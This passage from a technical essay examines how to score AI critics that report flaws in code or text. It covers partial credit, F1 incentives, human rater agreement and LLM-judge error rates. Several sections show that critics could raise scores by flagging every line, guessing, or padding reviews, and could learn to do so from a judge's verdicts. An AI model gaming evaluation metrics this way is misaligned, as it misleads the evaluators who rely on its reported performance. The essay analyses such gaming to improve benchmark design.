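where *C* is the total credit, *R* the number of reports and *K* the number of reference flaws. One more report, with credit *c*, changes this to 2(*C* + *c*) / (*R* + *K* + 1). The new value is higher exactly when *c* is greater than *C* / (*R* + *K*), which is half the current F1.

Adding a report lowers F1 if the report's credit is less than half the current F1. A report with no credit therefore lowers any F1 above zero, and lowers it more for a good critic than for a poor one. A near miss worth half a point never lowers F1, because F1 can't exceed 1. Any smaller fixed credit would discourage a critic with a high enough F1 from reporting near misses. The organizers of the MUC contests adopted the half point as a convention, but its effect on F1 is a good reason for it.

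Chinchor and Sundheim had noticed the double penalty in 1993. Precision and recall, they wrote, treat a wrong entry as if the program had made up one entry and missed another. For MUC-5 they therefore switched to an error rate that counts each wrong entry once:

error rate = (incorrect + ½ partial + missing + spurious) / (correct + partial + incorrect + missing + spurious)

In the example with ten flaws, the critic that stays silent about five has an error rate of 5/10, or 50%. If it reports all ten and the near misses count as incorrect, the rate is still 50%. If they count as partial, it falls to 25%. Silence therefore no longer has an advantage.

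Their two invented systems from the second section show the same thing. Both have an error rate of 73%, but F1 is about 30% for the one with many wrong entries and 37% for the one that leaves most of those entries blank. But error rate and F1 ranked the real programs in MUC-5 in the same order.

The error rate is harder to apply to critiques. The forms in MUC had labeled entries, so the scoring program could pair a wrong answer with the right one for the same entry. A critique has no such labels, so a matcher has to decide that a report is about a particular reference flaw before counting it as one wrong answer instead of a false alarm and a miss. But a matching criterion is supposed to settle whether the report is about that flaw in the first place.

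### When marking everything pays

Generous credit for location creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a 20-line program has four flaws, each on its own line. A careful critic reports two of them, with the correct location and cause for each. Another critic marks all 20 lines "this line may be wrong", and so gets the location right for all four flaws but the cause for none.

| Scoring rule | Careful critic: recall, F1 | Critic that marks every line: recall, F1 |
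|---|---|---|
| Full credit for the line alone | 50%, 67% | 100%, 33% |
| Half credit for the line, full credit with the cause | 50%, 67% | 50%, 17% |
| Credit only for the line and cause together | 50%, 67% | 0%, 0% |

If a report gets full credit for naming the right line, the critic that knows nothing has perfect recall. With half credit, its recall equals that of a critic that understood half of the flaws. F1 ranks the critics better because it includes precision, which the 16 false alarms lower. But evaluators with an incomplete list of flaws often report only recall, as Litvak and Luo and colleagues do, so extra guesses can raise a critic's score but never lower it. These evaluators need to limit the number of reports or check whether each report gives the right cause.

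F1 doesn't always prevent guessing either. If a guess has a probability *p* of hitting the right place and a hit earns credit *c*, guessing raises F1 on average when *p* × *c* is greater than half the current F1. For a critic with an F1 of 40%, a guess must be right more than 20% of the time if the place earns full credit, and more than 40% of the time if it earns half. Few critics could reach that by guessing lines. But when the location is a whole function and half of the functions are flawed, a blind guess is right half the time. Guessing then raises any F1 below 100% if the place earns full credit, but only an F1 below 50% if it earns half.

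Credit for a half-right report should depend on what the report gets right, rather than being a flat half point. A report that explains the flaw correctly but gets the borders of the passage slightly wrong shows that the critic found the flaw, and giving it credit encourages critics to report what they know. A report that marks the right line without explaining the flaw might be a lucky guess.

### Search time and wrong repairs

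One reason to give credit to a report that locates a flaw correctly but explains it wrongly is that finding a flaw often takes longer than understanding it. A programmer who knows that something is wrong on line 2 only has to examine one line instead of seven, or instead of thousands in a larger program. The false explanation may do no harm if the programmer reads the line without relying on it.

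The argument against giving credit is that readers sometimes act on the explanation. A reader who believes report B will add a check for negative numbers and consider the problem solved. A plausible but wrong explanation can be worse than none, because it leads the reader to stop looking for the real cause.

Either side can be right, depending on the reader and how much time a mistake wastes. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to find a bug unaided. With report B, a skeptical programmer looks at the line and finds the bug in 5 minutes. A trusting one spends 15 minutes on the wrong repair and then 30 searching for the bug, 45 in total. If a share *q* of programmers trust the report, the average time is 5 + 40*q* minutes, so the report saves time on average if *q* is below 62.5%.

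Now suppose that programmers who trust the report don't notice their mistake until users complain, and that each loses 450 minutes in total. The average becomes 5 + 445*q*, and the report helps only if fewer than about 6% of programmers trust it. For a security flaw, the threshold could be even lower. A report that leaves its readers worse off deserves a negative score, but none of the six schemes gives one. They penalize the report only by lowering precision, and they do so equally for harmless and dangerous false alarms.

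The risk is smaller for report C, which gives the right cause but a different line. A programmer who learns that all the rows are the same list can trace it back to where the program made it. This is an argument against requiring a code report to name the right line to get credit, at least when the program is short enough to search.

These figures are invented, and none of the schemes described here bases its weights on measurements of readers. An evaluator could take such measurements by giving programmers the same bug with report A, B, C or no report, and timing how long they take to repair it correctly. A reasonable credit for B would be the time it saves or adds compared with no report, as a share of the time A saves.

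## How reliably do human raters decide that two flaws are the same?

Partial-credit schemes rely on raters to tell what a report gets right. Evaluators usually treat human judgment as the standard, but even trained annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends and what type it is. Comparing two written descriptions should be easier, because the rater only has to recognize a flaw that someone else has already found.

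### One question about a recorded bug

The CriticGPT study from 2024 gives this idea some support. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 generation and is now of historical interest, but the raters' task hasn't changed. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then explain the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The paper illustrates this with the faulty line from our Python example. Contractors also tested each bug on an AI critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The study also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had described.

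Raters then read the recorded description and four critiques of the code, without knowing who or what had written them. For each critique, they answered "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included), with 4 for "I'm unsure". McAleese and colleagues call this measure *critique-bug inclusion*. Raters also judged whether the critique missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or contained an invented problem.

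They measured agreement between raters with *Krippendorff's alpha*. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Unlike the simplest form of kappa, it can treat a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7, and it works with any number of raters. The formula is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

One common way to measure disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. Suppose one rater gives four critiques 7, 7, 1 and 2, and another gives them 6, 7, 1 and 1. The average squared difference is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.5. The chance level is 17.7, the average squared difference over all pairs of the eight ratings, whichever critiques they belong to. Alpha is then 1 − 0.5/17.7, or 0.97. If the second rater had given the first critique a 1 instead of a 6, alpha would fall to 0.49.

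Alpha was higher for the question about the recorded bug than for the questions about missed problems, nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues think this is because that question is more objective. That seems right, since a rater can answer it by comparing two texts, while calling something a nitpick means judging how much it matters.

Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when they judged ordinary ChatGPT code without a recorded bug. They agreed more when the code had an inserted bug with a description. The description may not fully explain the higher agreement, because the inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the natural ones, and a severe bug may make the better critique more obvious.

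The question doesn't define what counts as "pointing out" a problem. Almost any rater would give Report A from the first section a 7, but the half-right reports are harder to rate. A rater who thinks of the bug as a faulty line might accept D, which repairs that line, and reject C, which marks another. A rater who thinks of it as a misunderstanding about lists might do the opposite. The contractors had further instructions on how to choose between answers, but if an evaluator copies only the question, each rater has to decide how to choose.

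The seven-point scale doesn't solve the problem because its middle means doubt, so a rater who is quite sure that report C is half right has no way to record that. The rating also applies to the whole critique, so a critique with ten reports gets a 7 if any one of them describes the bug. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, which is one reason they needed separate questions about nitpicks and invented problems.

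High agreement doesn't show that the raters applied the criterion the evaluator wanted, either. If every rater accepts D, alpha will be high, but the ratings won't measure whether the critic understood the bug, which may be what the evaluator wanted to know.

### Two lists of interface problems

Usability researchers were matching lists of flaws long before language models could write them. They watch people use a website or program, or inspect it themselves, and list the problems that users have. Different evaluators often produce quite different lists, which the field calls the *evaluator effect*. It is usually measured by *any-two agreement*, which is the number of problems on both evaluators' lists divided by the number of distinct problems on either list, averaged over all pairs of evaluators.

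Any-two agreement depends heavily on the matcher. If two evaluators list five problems each and the matcher finds two matches, they share two of eight distinct problems, or 25%. If a more lenient matcher finds four matches in the same lists, they share four of six, or 67%.

In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 such results, which ranged from 4% to 75% with a median of 27%. Most of the published figures come from studies that did not define when two descriptions were about the same problem. Sauro counted only one study that did, but at least one other in the review borrowed its definition.

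Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, tested how much the criterion matters. They gave 52 novice evaluators the same set of problem descriptions, taken from three studies in which users had thought aloud while they worked. The evaluators matched the descriptions with one of four techniques:

- They looked for problems with similar solutions.
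- They grouped the problems as part of setting priorities for the owner of the program.
- They used a model that Lavery and colleagues had proposed for structured problem reports.
- They used the User Action Framework, a scheme for classifying usability problems.

The matching techniques produced different numbers of groups and ungrouped problems, and which problems the evaluators grouped together also varied. The evaluators reported paying attention to different things depending on the technique. A study that compares two methods of finding problems could therefore reach a different conclusion if the problems were matched differently.

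In a separate experiment, also published in 2008, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, first alone and later in teams. Ten experts in human–computer interaction independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. In a review, Sauro reports agreement of 41% for experts matching alone and 47% for groups of students.

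Individuals, teams and experts all found an evaluator effect of about the same size, but they fundamentally disagreed about which problems were alike. The same thing could happen in a test of AI critics. Suppose two experts check a critique against 100 reference flaws and each counts 50 hits, but only 40 of the hits are the same flaws. Both report a recall of 50%, although they disagree about 20 of the 100 flaws. The disagreement may do little harm if someone only wants an average, but it matters more if they use the individual verdicts, for example to train a critic or to find out which kinds of flaws it misses.

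### Is there a correct matching?

Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that researchers shouldn't assume a correct matching exists. They see matching as a way to make sense of a set of problems, so two people with different aims can group the same problems differently without either being wrong. They also identify matching as a key factor in the evaluator effect.

Matching can't fully explain that effect. In Sauro's review, median agreement rises to 59% in studies where the evaluators watched the same users. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts it at about 17% in studies where researchers controlled little. Both kinds of study required matching problems, so much of the difference probably comes from what the evaluators had seen.

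An older, more optimistic view is that raters disagree because researchers have matched problems carelessly, using poor descriptions and rules, and that better ones should increase agreement. *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* (Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson, 1997) examined how researchers match the problems that an expert predicts with those that users actually have. It found that existing approaches lacked rigor or generality, set out requirements for better procedures, and proposed a structured report format to meet one of them.

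The comparison of four techniques doesn't decide between these views, even though one of the techniques was Lavery and colleagues' own. Raters who group problems by solution are judging something different from raters who group them by type, so we would expect their results to differ. Deciding between the views requires knowing whether raters who apply the same rule to well-written reports still disagree. The experts' disagreement in the second experiment suggests that expertise alone doesn't produce a shared answer, but it is weaker evidence about what a strict shared rule could do.

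Comparing two evaluators' lists also differs from scoring a critique. In usability research, neither list is the standard, and both may be brief. A planted bug can come with a full record, and McAleese and colleagues' raters agreed relatively well when they had a description of the bug. Hornbæk and Frøkjær's skepticism therefore applies less to planted flaws than to flaws collected from earlier reviewers' comments. Even with a perfect record, though, nobody can say whether report C matches until the evaluator decides whether the line counts.

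### Where the disagreement comes from

*Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006) shows how hard it can be to apply one explicit rule. In the study, 44 practitioners and graduate students watched the same ten-minute recording of people using the film website IMDb and reported the problems they saw. Three judges matched the reports to a master list, which ended up with 41 problems. Their rule was that two problems were the same if fixing either one would also fix the other.

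The requirement that fixing either problem would also fix the other keeps broad complaints apart from narrow ones. For example, one evaluator might write that a search page is confusing and another that its button has an unclear label. Making the whole page clear would include fixing the label, but a new label wouldn't make the rest of the page clear, so these are different problems.

Two judges who apply the same rule to the same reports could still disagree if they have different fixes in mind. A judge who imagines fixing the Python bug by building separate rows on line 2 would count reports A and C as the same problem, because that change deals with both. A judge who imagines repairing C by changing only line 6 would count them as different, because the shared rows that A describes would still be there.

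Much of the difficulty came from *granularity*, the amount that an evaluator puts into one description. These are the 378 descriptions that Capra's study had to interpret:

| What the description covers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, which the evaluator describes only once | 151 | 40% |
| One problem, which the evaluator also describes elsewhere | 126 | 33% |
| Several problems | 101 | 27% |

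Pairing each description with a single problem worked for only two fifths of the descriptions. Capra's judges could match a description to several problems, so they did not have to choose just one.

Short descriptions make it harder for raters to agree. "The search doesn't work" could mean that users can't find the search box, that the results are in a strange order, or that the page is slow. Raters could mark a description as too vague to match, but they differ in how much they are willing to guess.

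Usability evaluators describe different parts of the same chain of events, as people do when they report bugs in code. One may write that users overlooked a button and another that the button has the same color as the background. Capra treats a usability problem as something a user experiences because of a design flaw, and accepts a suggested solution as implying the problem it would fix. Judges can use this definition to connect symptom, cause and remedy, and by the same reasoning report D would count. A rater without such a definition has to decide whether a symptom is enough for a match, and may decide differently from one report to the next.

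Raters often have to infer what the critic meant. In 24 cases, an evaluator had combined several problems that appeared nowhere else in the report and rated the whole group severe. It wasn't clear whether each problem was severe, only one was, or they became severe in combination. Capra counted all of them as severe. Capra gave no credit for seven descriptions that mentioned a problem but were labeled "positive finding", because a reader might not realize that anything needed fixing.

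Requiring an evaluator to rate a problem as severe, as well as mention it, can change the results considerably. On average, practitioners mentioned 34% of the severe problems on the master list and students mentioned 33%. With the severity requirement, the figures fell to 21% and 17%. The stricter rule makes sense if a developer will ignore anything labeled minor, while the looser one is better for finding out what an evaluator noticed.

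### What raters can do about it

Lavery and colleagues' argument suggests structured fields as a remedy. If every report has separate entries for the place, cause, effect and fix, a rater doesn't have to guess which of these a sentence describes. The evidence that this improves matching is thin. *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* (Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues, 2011) describes two studies in which a longer structured form raised the validity of predicted problems (the share that user tests confirmed) from 31% to between 48% and 63%. But the form also made evaluators justify keeping or dropping each problem, and the studies measured the quality of the predictions, not whether raters agreed on matches.

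Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir (2007) compared a web tool for reporting problems with reports on paper and found that reliability between evaluators did not differ significantly. Practitioners also rarely use the published formats. *Analysis in Practical Usability Evaluation* (Følstad, Law and Hornbæk, 2012) surveyed 155 practitioners about their latest evaluation. Of those who answered the question about format, 4% had used one from a standard or the literature, 55% had used their own or their company's, and 41% had written plain prose. An evaluator of AI critics has an advantage because a prompt can require the same fields in every report.

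To deal with differences that fields can't remove, the evaluator can show raters worked borderline cases before scoring, using reports like B, C and D and giving the verdict and reason for each. Capra's judges practiced on two reports and then discussed their matches with the experimenter. McAleese and colleagues answered contractors' questions about individual tasks in a shared chat channel. Neither study measured how much this helped. An evaluator could measure the effect of training by having raters score one batch before it and a comparable batch afterward.

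Hiding the source of a critique removes a known bias, though it doesn't make an ambiguous report any clearer. While producing training data, McAleese and colleagues' contractors usually scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did. The researchers therefore made sure that nobody rated their own work in the evaluation. Capra's judges didn't know whether a report came from a student or a practitioner, and didn't see most of the evaluators' severity ratings.

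The most time-consuming remedy is to use several raters and resolve their disagreements. Capra accepted a match if at least two of the three judges had independently proposed it, and then reviewed every match that only one judge had proposed. The whole process, including compiling the master list, took about 170 hours, or 27 minutes for each of the 378 descriptions.

If each of three raters is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right with probability

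*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Voting corrects occasional slips, such as overlooking a sentence, but it does much less when raters understand the criterion differently. If two of them think that a correct fix is enough and the third wants an explanation, the result reflects the majority's interpretation, and a vote by three other people could give the opposite result.

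When raters discuss their decisions, they may also agree because agreeing is easier. In *Problems of Consolidating Usability Problems*, Law and Hvannberg (2008) had ten computer science students extract problems from written records of two people using an e-learning platform. The students merged similar problems alone, then did so again in pairs about a week later. They merged 39% of the problems on one task and 51% on the other when working alone, compared with 81% and 77% in pairs. The researchers saw signs of social pressure and noticed that pairs avoided arguments by moving to broad categories that would fit almost any problem.

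Part of that increase comes from a difference in what the students compared. Working alone, each student compared problems from two different users. In pairs, they compared two lists drawn from the same records, which should have contained more true duplicates. But quite a few students also merged problems that they had kept apart when working alone, which suggests that the pairs were also more lenient.

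Hvannberg and Law (2017), in *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively*, repeated the study with eight students and again found that evaluators merged problems much more in pairs than alone. Confidence rose for 56% of the problems that pairs merged, compared with 25% of those that individuals merged. The study had no correct answers to compare against, so it can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

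Merging more problems raises any-two agreement whether or not the merged problems are the same. This complicates one of Hornbæk and Frøkjær's findings, that teams appeared to agree better than individuals and were happier with their matches. Raters should therefore record their verdicts separately before they talk, as Capra's judges did, and the evaluator should publish the level of agreement before discussion. An adjudicator can then give a reason for each disputed match, which shows whether the dispute came from a slip or from a gap in the criterion.

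Where the raters still disagree, the evaluator can report recall as a range instead of settling each disputed match. For the two experts who each counted 50 hits but agreed on only 40, recall is 40% if both must accept a match and 60% if one is enough. A five-point lead over another critic would mean little on that test unless it held under both rules.

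## How reliably do LLM judges decide that two flaws are the same?

Capra's process took about 170 hours to match 378 descriptions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does similar work on all 1,000 pull requests in SWR-Bench for about $1.57. Large tests of critics therefore mostly rely on LLM judges, and their scores depend on how often the judge accepts a wrong match or rejects a correct one.

### What the judge sees and returns

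*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the claims in a summary that its source text doesn't support. The judge, GPT-4o, receives the summary, the reference errors and the critic's list of errors, but not the source text.

In one of their examples, the summary says that police in Peru clashed with squatters at a gold mine in the north of the country. The reference list gives three errors in the summary, because the source text doesn't mention Peru, gold or the north. The critic also reports three flaws, which are the word "north", the word "gold" and the omission of the dead and injured officers. The judge returns a short table that pairs the first two reports with their reference errors and marks the third as unmatched, so precision and recall are both two thirds.

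The judge is prompted to work step by step and to reject vague reports. Two descriptions match if they identify the same fact as wrong, "regardless of why that fact is considered incorrect". A report that identifies the right fact but gives the wrong reason therefore counts as a match. For example, if the critic had written that the text places the mine in Bolivia, the report would match the error about Peru, even though the text names no country. The judge couldn't have detected the critic's false claim, because it isn't given the text.

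The judge in FLAWS, the benchmark of errors planted in machine learning papers, has an even narrower task. It compares the excerpts the critic quoted with the excerpts that contain the planted error, and accepts a pair if they are the same passage or one contains the other. It is prompted not to assess whether the passage is really wrong, and it does not use the critic's explanation.

In SWR-Bench, the judge first splits a free-form review into separate reports and gives each report one of 11 types. It then decides, for each reference flaw, whether any report covers it. The splitting affects precision, because if the judge divides one irrelevant comment into three reports, the critic gets three false positives instead of one.

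### How often judges agree with people

To test their judge, Zeng and colleagues had three human experts and three versions of the judge score the same 100 reviews. The three versions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a majority vote of three Flash runs. Kappa between pairs of raters on whether a review hit a reference flaw ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, with the highest agreement between the two Gemini models.

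When assigning types, the LLM judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. Kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 between judges and people, and from 0.61 to 0.76 among people.

An evaluator could also skip matching and ask a model how good the review is. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 pairs of reviews, using three experts to choose the better review in each pair. The matching method favored the review with more hits and fewer false positives, while the scoring method favored the one that a model rated higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Both methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

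Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, ran a similar comparison for MCR-Bench, a benchmark of multi-round code reviews. For a 10% sample of the reviews, four experienced developers determined what share of the recorded defects each review found. The researchers then measured how well automatic scores agreed with the developers' figures, using a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They tried three judge models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.

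| Automatic method | Agreement with people on the better review (SWR-Bench) | Agreement with people on the share of defects found (MCR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no hit judgments | 0.53 to 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Quality score from a model | 0.31 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | −0.41 to −0.35 | 0.27 |
| Another person | 0.56 to 0.63 | – |

In both MCR-Bench and SWR-Bench, hit judgments agreed with people better than quality scores did. The MCR-Bench comparison is biased toward hit judgments, because the human figure is itself a hit rate, while a quality score also covers things like clarity. The SWR-Bench comparison is more convincing because the experts chose the review they thought was better. BLEU predicted their choices worse than chance.

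The MCR-Bench figures also measure agreement on totals rather than on individual matches. If a review covers two of four defects and the judge credits it with the other two, the judge and the developers still agree that it covers 50%.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared GPT-4o's individual matches with those of people who followed the same instructions. The comparison covered 140 summaries, four critics and several ways of prompting the critics. People also made 95% of the matches that GPT-4o made (a precision of 0.95), and GPT-4o found 92% of the matches that people made (a recall of 0.92). Because the instructions were to ignore the critic's reasons, these figures show that GPT-4o can follow the instructions, but not whether it could recognize a wrong reason.

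### A judge that gives grades

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic methods can describe the kinds of questions that a language model tends to get wrong, such as problems that involve multiplying fractions. An LLM judge, o3-mini, rated how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). "Requires addition of fractions" got a 3 against a pattern that covered both addition and subtraction.

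o3-mini and a single human judge both rated the output of one method. Their ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.84 when large disagreements counted much more than small ones, and 0.74 when each disagreement counted in proportion to its size.

The higher figure, 0.84, is the less useful one if the evaluator needs a yes-or-no decision on whether two flaws match. Stringham and colleagues checked descriptions by hand and found that those rated 4 were generally detailed enough, while those rated 3 often left out something important. An evaluator could therefore count ratings of 4 and 5 as matches. But the weighting behind the 0.84 treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as only a sixteenth as serious as one between 1 and 5, even though it changes whether the flaw counts as a match.

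The researchers also call their final measure "recall", but it is the average of the best grade for each known pattern. An average of 3 could mean that every pattern got a 3, or that half got a 5 and half got a 1. This average can't be compared with the share of flaws a critic found.

### Comparing a judge with edit distance

When a critic has to quote the faulty passage, a program can do much of the matching without a language model. Xi and colleagues used both methods in FLAWS. Their program counts the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one excerpt into the other, and calculates

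similarity = 1 − edits / words in the longer excerpt

Suppose the reference passage is "Patients took 50 g of aspirin every day" and the critic quotes "Patients took 50 g of aspirin daily". Replacing one word and deleting another turns the first into the second. The longer passage has eight words, so the similarity is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The program accepts anything above 0.5. It also compares each excerpt with the individual sentences and runs of sentences in the other, so quoting some extra text doesn't prevent a match.

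Xi and colleagues chose this measure partly because it accounts for word order. They note that "algorithm A is better than B" and "algorithm B is better than A" contain the same words but mean opposite things. Yet because only two of the six words differ, the phrases have a similarity of 0.67 and would pass the threshold. This matters little for finding a passage in a paper, but it makes edit distance unsuitable for comparing explanations.

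In a pilot with 190 cases, the judge and the edit-distance program gave the same verdict in 167, or 88%. Xi and colleagues counted a hit if either method accepted an excerpt. This catches matches that one method misses, but it also includes the false matches from each. In one of the paper's examples, the judge rejected all seven of Grok 4's excerpts, but Grok still got a hit because one excerpt had a similarity of 0.62.

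The researchers then tested the combined method on 29 other papers, with two annotators for each paper. These are the 253 cases in which the annotators agreed:

| | Combined method: hit | Combined method: no hit |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators: hit** | 62 | 1 |
| **Annotators: no hit** | 6 | 184 |

In this table, the matcher's *sensitivity*, the share of true hits it accepts, is 62 of 63, or 98%. Its *false-match rate*, the share of true misses it accepts, is 6 of 190, or 3.2%.

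These rates leave out the 32 cases on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. Because the verdict is yes or no, the combined method must have agreed with exactly one annotator in each of them. Over all 285 cases, it therefore agreed with an individual annotator (246 + 16)/285, or 92%, of the time on average, compared with 97% when those 32 are left out. The annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time, so "as good as a person" describes the method better than "almost perfect".

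### Why easy cases make a judge look good

Most pairs of a reported flaw and a reference flaw are obviously different, such as a misspelled variable and a missing permission check. A judge can therefore reach high agreement while failing on the pairs that are hard to tell apart.

Suppose that a validation set has 1,000 pairs. People call 150 of them matches. Another 800 are obviously unrelated, and 50 are near misses, such as reports that mark the right line but give a false cause. A judge accepts all the matches, rejects all the unrelated pairs and wrongly accepts every near miss. It agrees with people on 95% of the pairs. Kappa is

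(0.95 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.83

where 0.71 is the agreement expected by chance. That is within the range that Zeng and colleagues report, although this judge can't recognize a single false cause. Kappa corrects for guessing, but not for easy questions.

The existing studies probably contain many easy cases. In SWR-Bench, the review tools found between 11% and 28% of the reference flaws, so most verdicts are rejections. In FLAWS, 190 of the 253 agreed cases were misses. Stringham and colleagues report an average gap of 0.051 points between o3-mini's ratings and the human judge's. If that is the gap between individual ratings, a kappa of 0.74 is possible only if a single grade made up about 80% or more of the ratings.

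Small samples add to the problem. SWR-Bench averages 0.95 reference flaws per pull request, so a random sample of 100 reviews would involve about 95. At a recall of around 20%, only about 19 of those would be hits, and each hit the judge got wrong would lower its measured sensitivity by about five points. A perfect result on a small sample can also mislead. *JuICE* checked 50 pairs by hand and found no errors, but a judge that is wrong 5.8% of the time would still pass such a check once in 20 attempts.

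None of these studies gives separate results for reports that locate a flaw correctly but explain it wrongly. The rules for FLAWS and for the summaries don't require a correct explanation, so their validation couldn't test whether judges reject wrong ones. Such reports may be a small share of a random sample in the other benchmarks, but they are common in some kinds of work, such as Sun and Meng's tests on vulnerable code. A judge that accepted wrong explanations there would miss the lucky guesses that the researchers wanted to count.

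A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the judge is reliable either. The judge that Pinzger and colleagues used accepted nearly every explanation of a correctly marked statement. The critics may well have understood those statements, but a judge that accepted almost any explanation, right or wrong, would produce the same figures.

### Do several judges do better than one?

As with human raters, taking the majority verdict of several LLM judges helps only when the judges make different mistakes.

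In SWR-Bench, the majority vote of three Flash runs agreed with people about as well as a single run did. Voting across runs of the same model can remove only random errors, and the model apparently made few of those.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that LLM judges from different companies often fail in the same places. Their study is indirect evidence here because it tests grading with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for essays, chatbot replies and other texts, rather than flaw matching. They compared three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

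The researchers compared 84 of the most confident errors by one decision model, Jev, with the three LLM judges' answers in the same cases. The judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors. When the judges' verdicts were combined, no typical jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

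Some of these "errors" may not be the judges' fault. Several people rated 72 of Jev's 84 cases, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. The recorded answer in those 62 cases was the rounded average of their ratings, so a judge that chose another answer wasn't clearly wrong. But flaw matching has disputed cases like these, such as report C, and judges may well all favor the same answer on those too.

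Two LLM judges may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than agreement between a judge and a person. A second judge can still reveal that a verdict is unstable if it disagrees with the first.

### How a judge's errors change recall

A small error rate can have a large effect on recall when a critic finds few flaws. Let *r* be the critic's true recall, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-match rate. The judge accepts a share *s* of the flaws that the critic found, and wrongly accepts a share *f* of those it missed:

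observed recall = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

With a sensitivity of 92% and a false-match rate of 5%, this gives the following results.

| True recall | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 4.0% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 2.5% | 48.5% |
| 80% | 73.6% | 1.0% | 74.6% |

The weakest critic's observed recall is almost twice its true recall, and more than half of its apparent hits are false. The strongest critic's observed recall is more than five points too low. With these error rates, observed recall is too high for any critic whose true recall is below 38% and too low for any above that, so critics look more alike than they are.

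The 5% here is a false-match rate, which an evaluator shouldn't confuse with one minus the judge's precision. Precision also depends on the share of reports that are true matches, so a precision measured on good critics doesn't carry over to bad ones. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 reports are true matches. A judge with 92% sensitivity and 95% precision accepts 460 of them and about 24 of the other 500, so its false-match rate is 4.8%. If a weaker critic produces only 50 true matches in 1,000 reports, the same judge accepts 46 of them and about 46 of the other 950, and its precision falls to 50%.

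The length of a critique matters as well. Suppose the judge compares each comment with a flaw that the critic missed, and wrongly accepts 2% of these comparisons. If its errors are independent, a critique with *n* comments gets a false hit on that flaw with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a judge wrongly matches a comment to a given flaw 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it credits a critic with a flaw the critic missed is 18% for ten comments and 45% for thirty. It would be 64% for 51 comments, which is about how many the best system in Litvak's test made per paper. Suppose two critics each find 20% of the flaws, and the judge never rejects a true match. If one critic writes three comments per work and the other thirty, their observed recall is 25% and 56%, even though the 27 extra comments found no additional flaws.

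The judge's errors on a real critique are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that accepts one vague comment may accept others like it for the same flaw. The true effect would then be smaller than if the errors were independent, but in the same direction, so a critic trained on the judge's verdicts could still learn to write longer reviews without finding more flaws.

### Correcting the score

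If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for *r* gives an estimate of true recall:

*r* = (observed recall − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In FLAWS, GPT-5 had an observed recall of 39.1% with up to ten excerpts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 19.8%. Correcting for the 98.4% sensitivity and 3.2% false-match rate measured in the validation study lowers these figures to 37.7% and 17.5%, which hardly changes the difference between the models.

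The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. Six false matches in 190 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 6.7%, which puts Gemini's recall between about 14% and 19%. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases aren't independent (the annotators judged five critics on the same papers) and the calculation leaves out the disputed cases.

The rates also have to come from critiques like the ones being scored. The 3.2% rate applies to whole lists, which averaged about six excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an observed recall of 5.2% with a single excerpt, and the same correction would reduce that to 2.1%. This is probably much too low, because the matcher has far fewer chances to make a mistake with one excerpt.

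If two critics have different false-match rates, because one writes longer or vaguer reports, applying the same correction to both won't rank them correctly. The evaluator then needs to measure each critic's rates separately.

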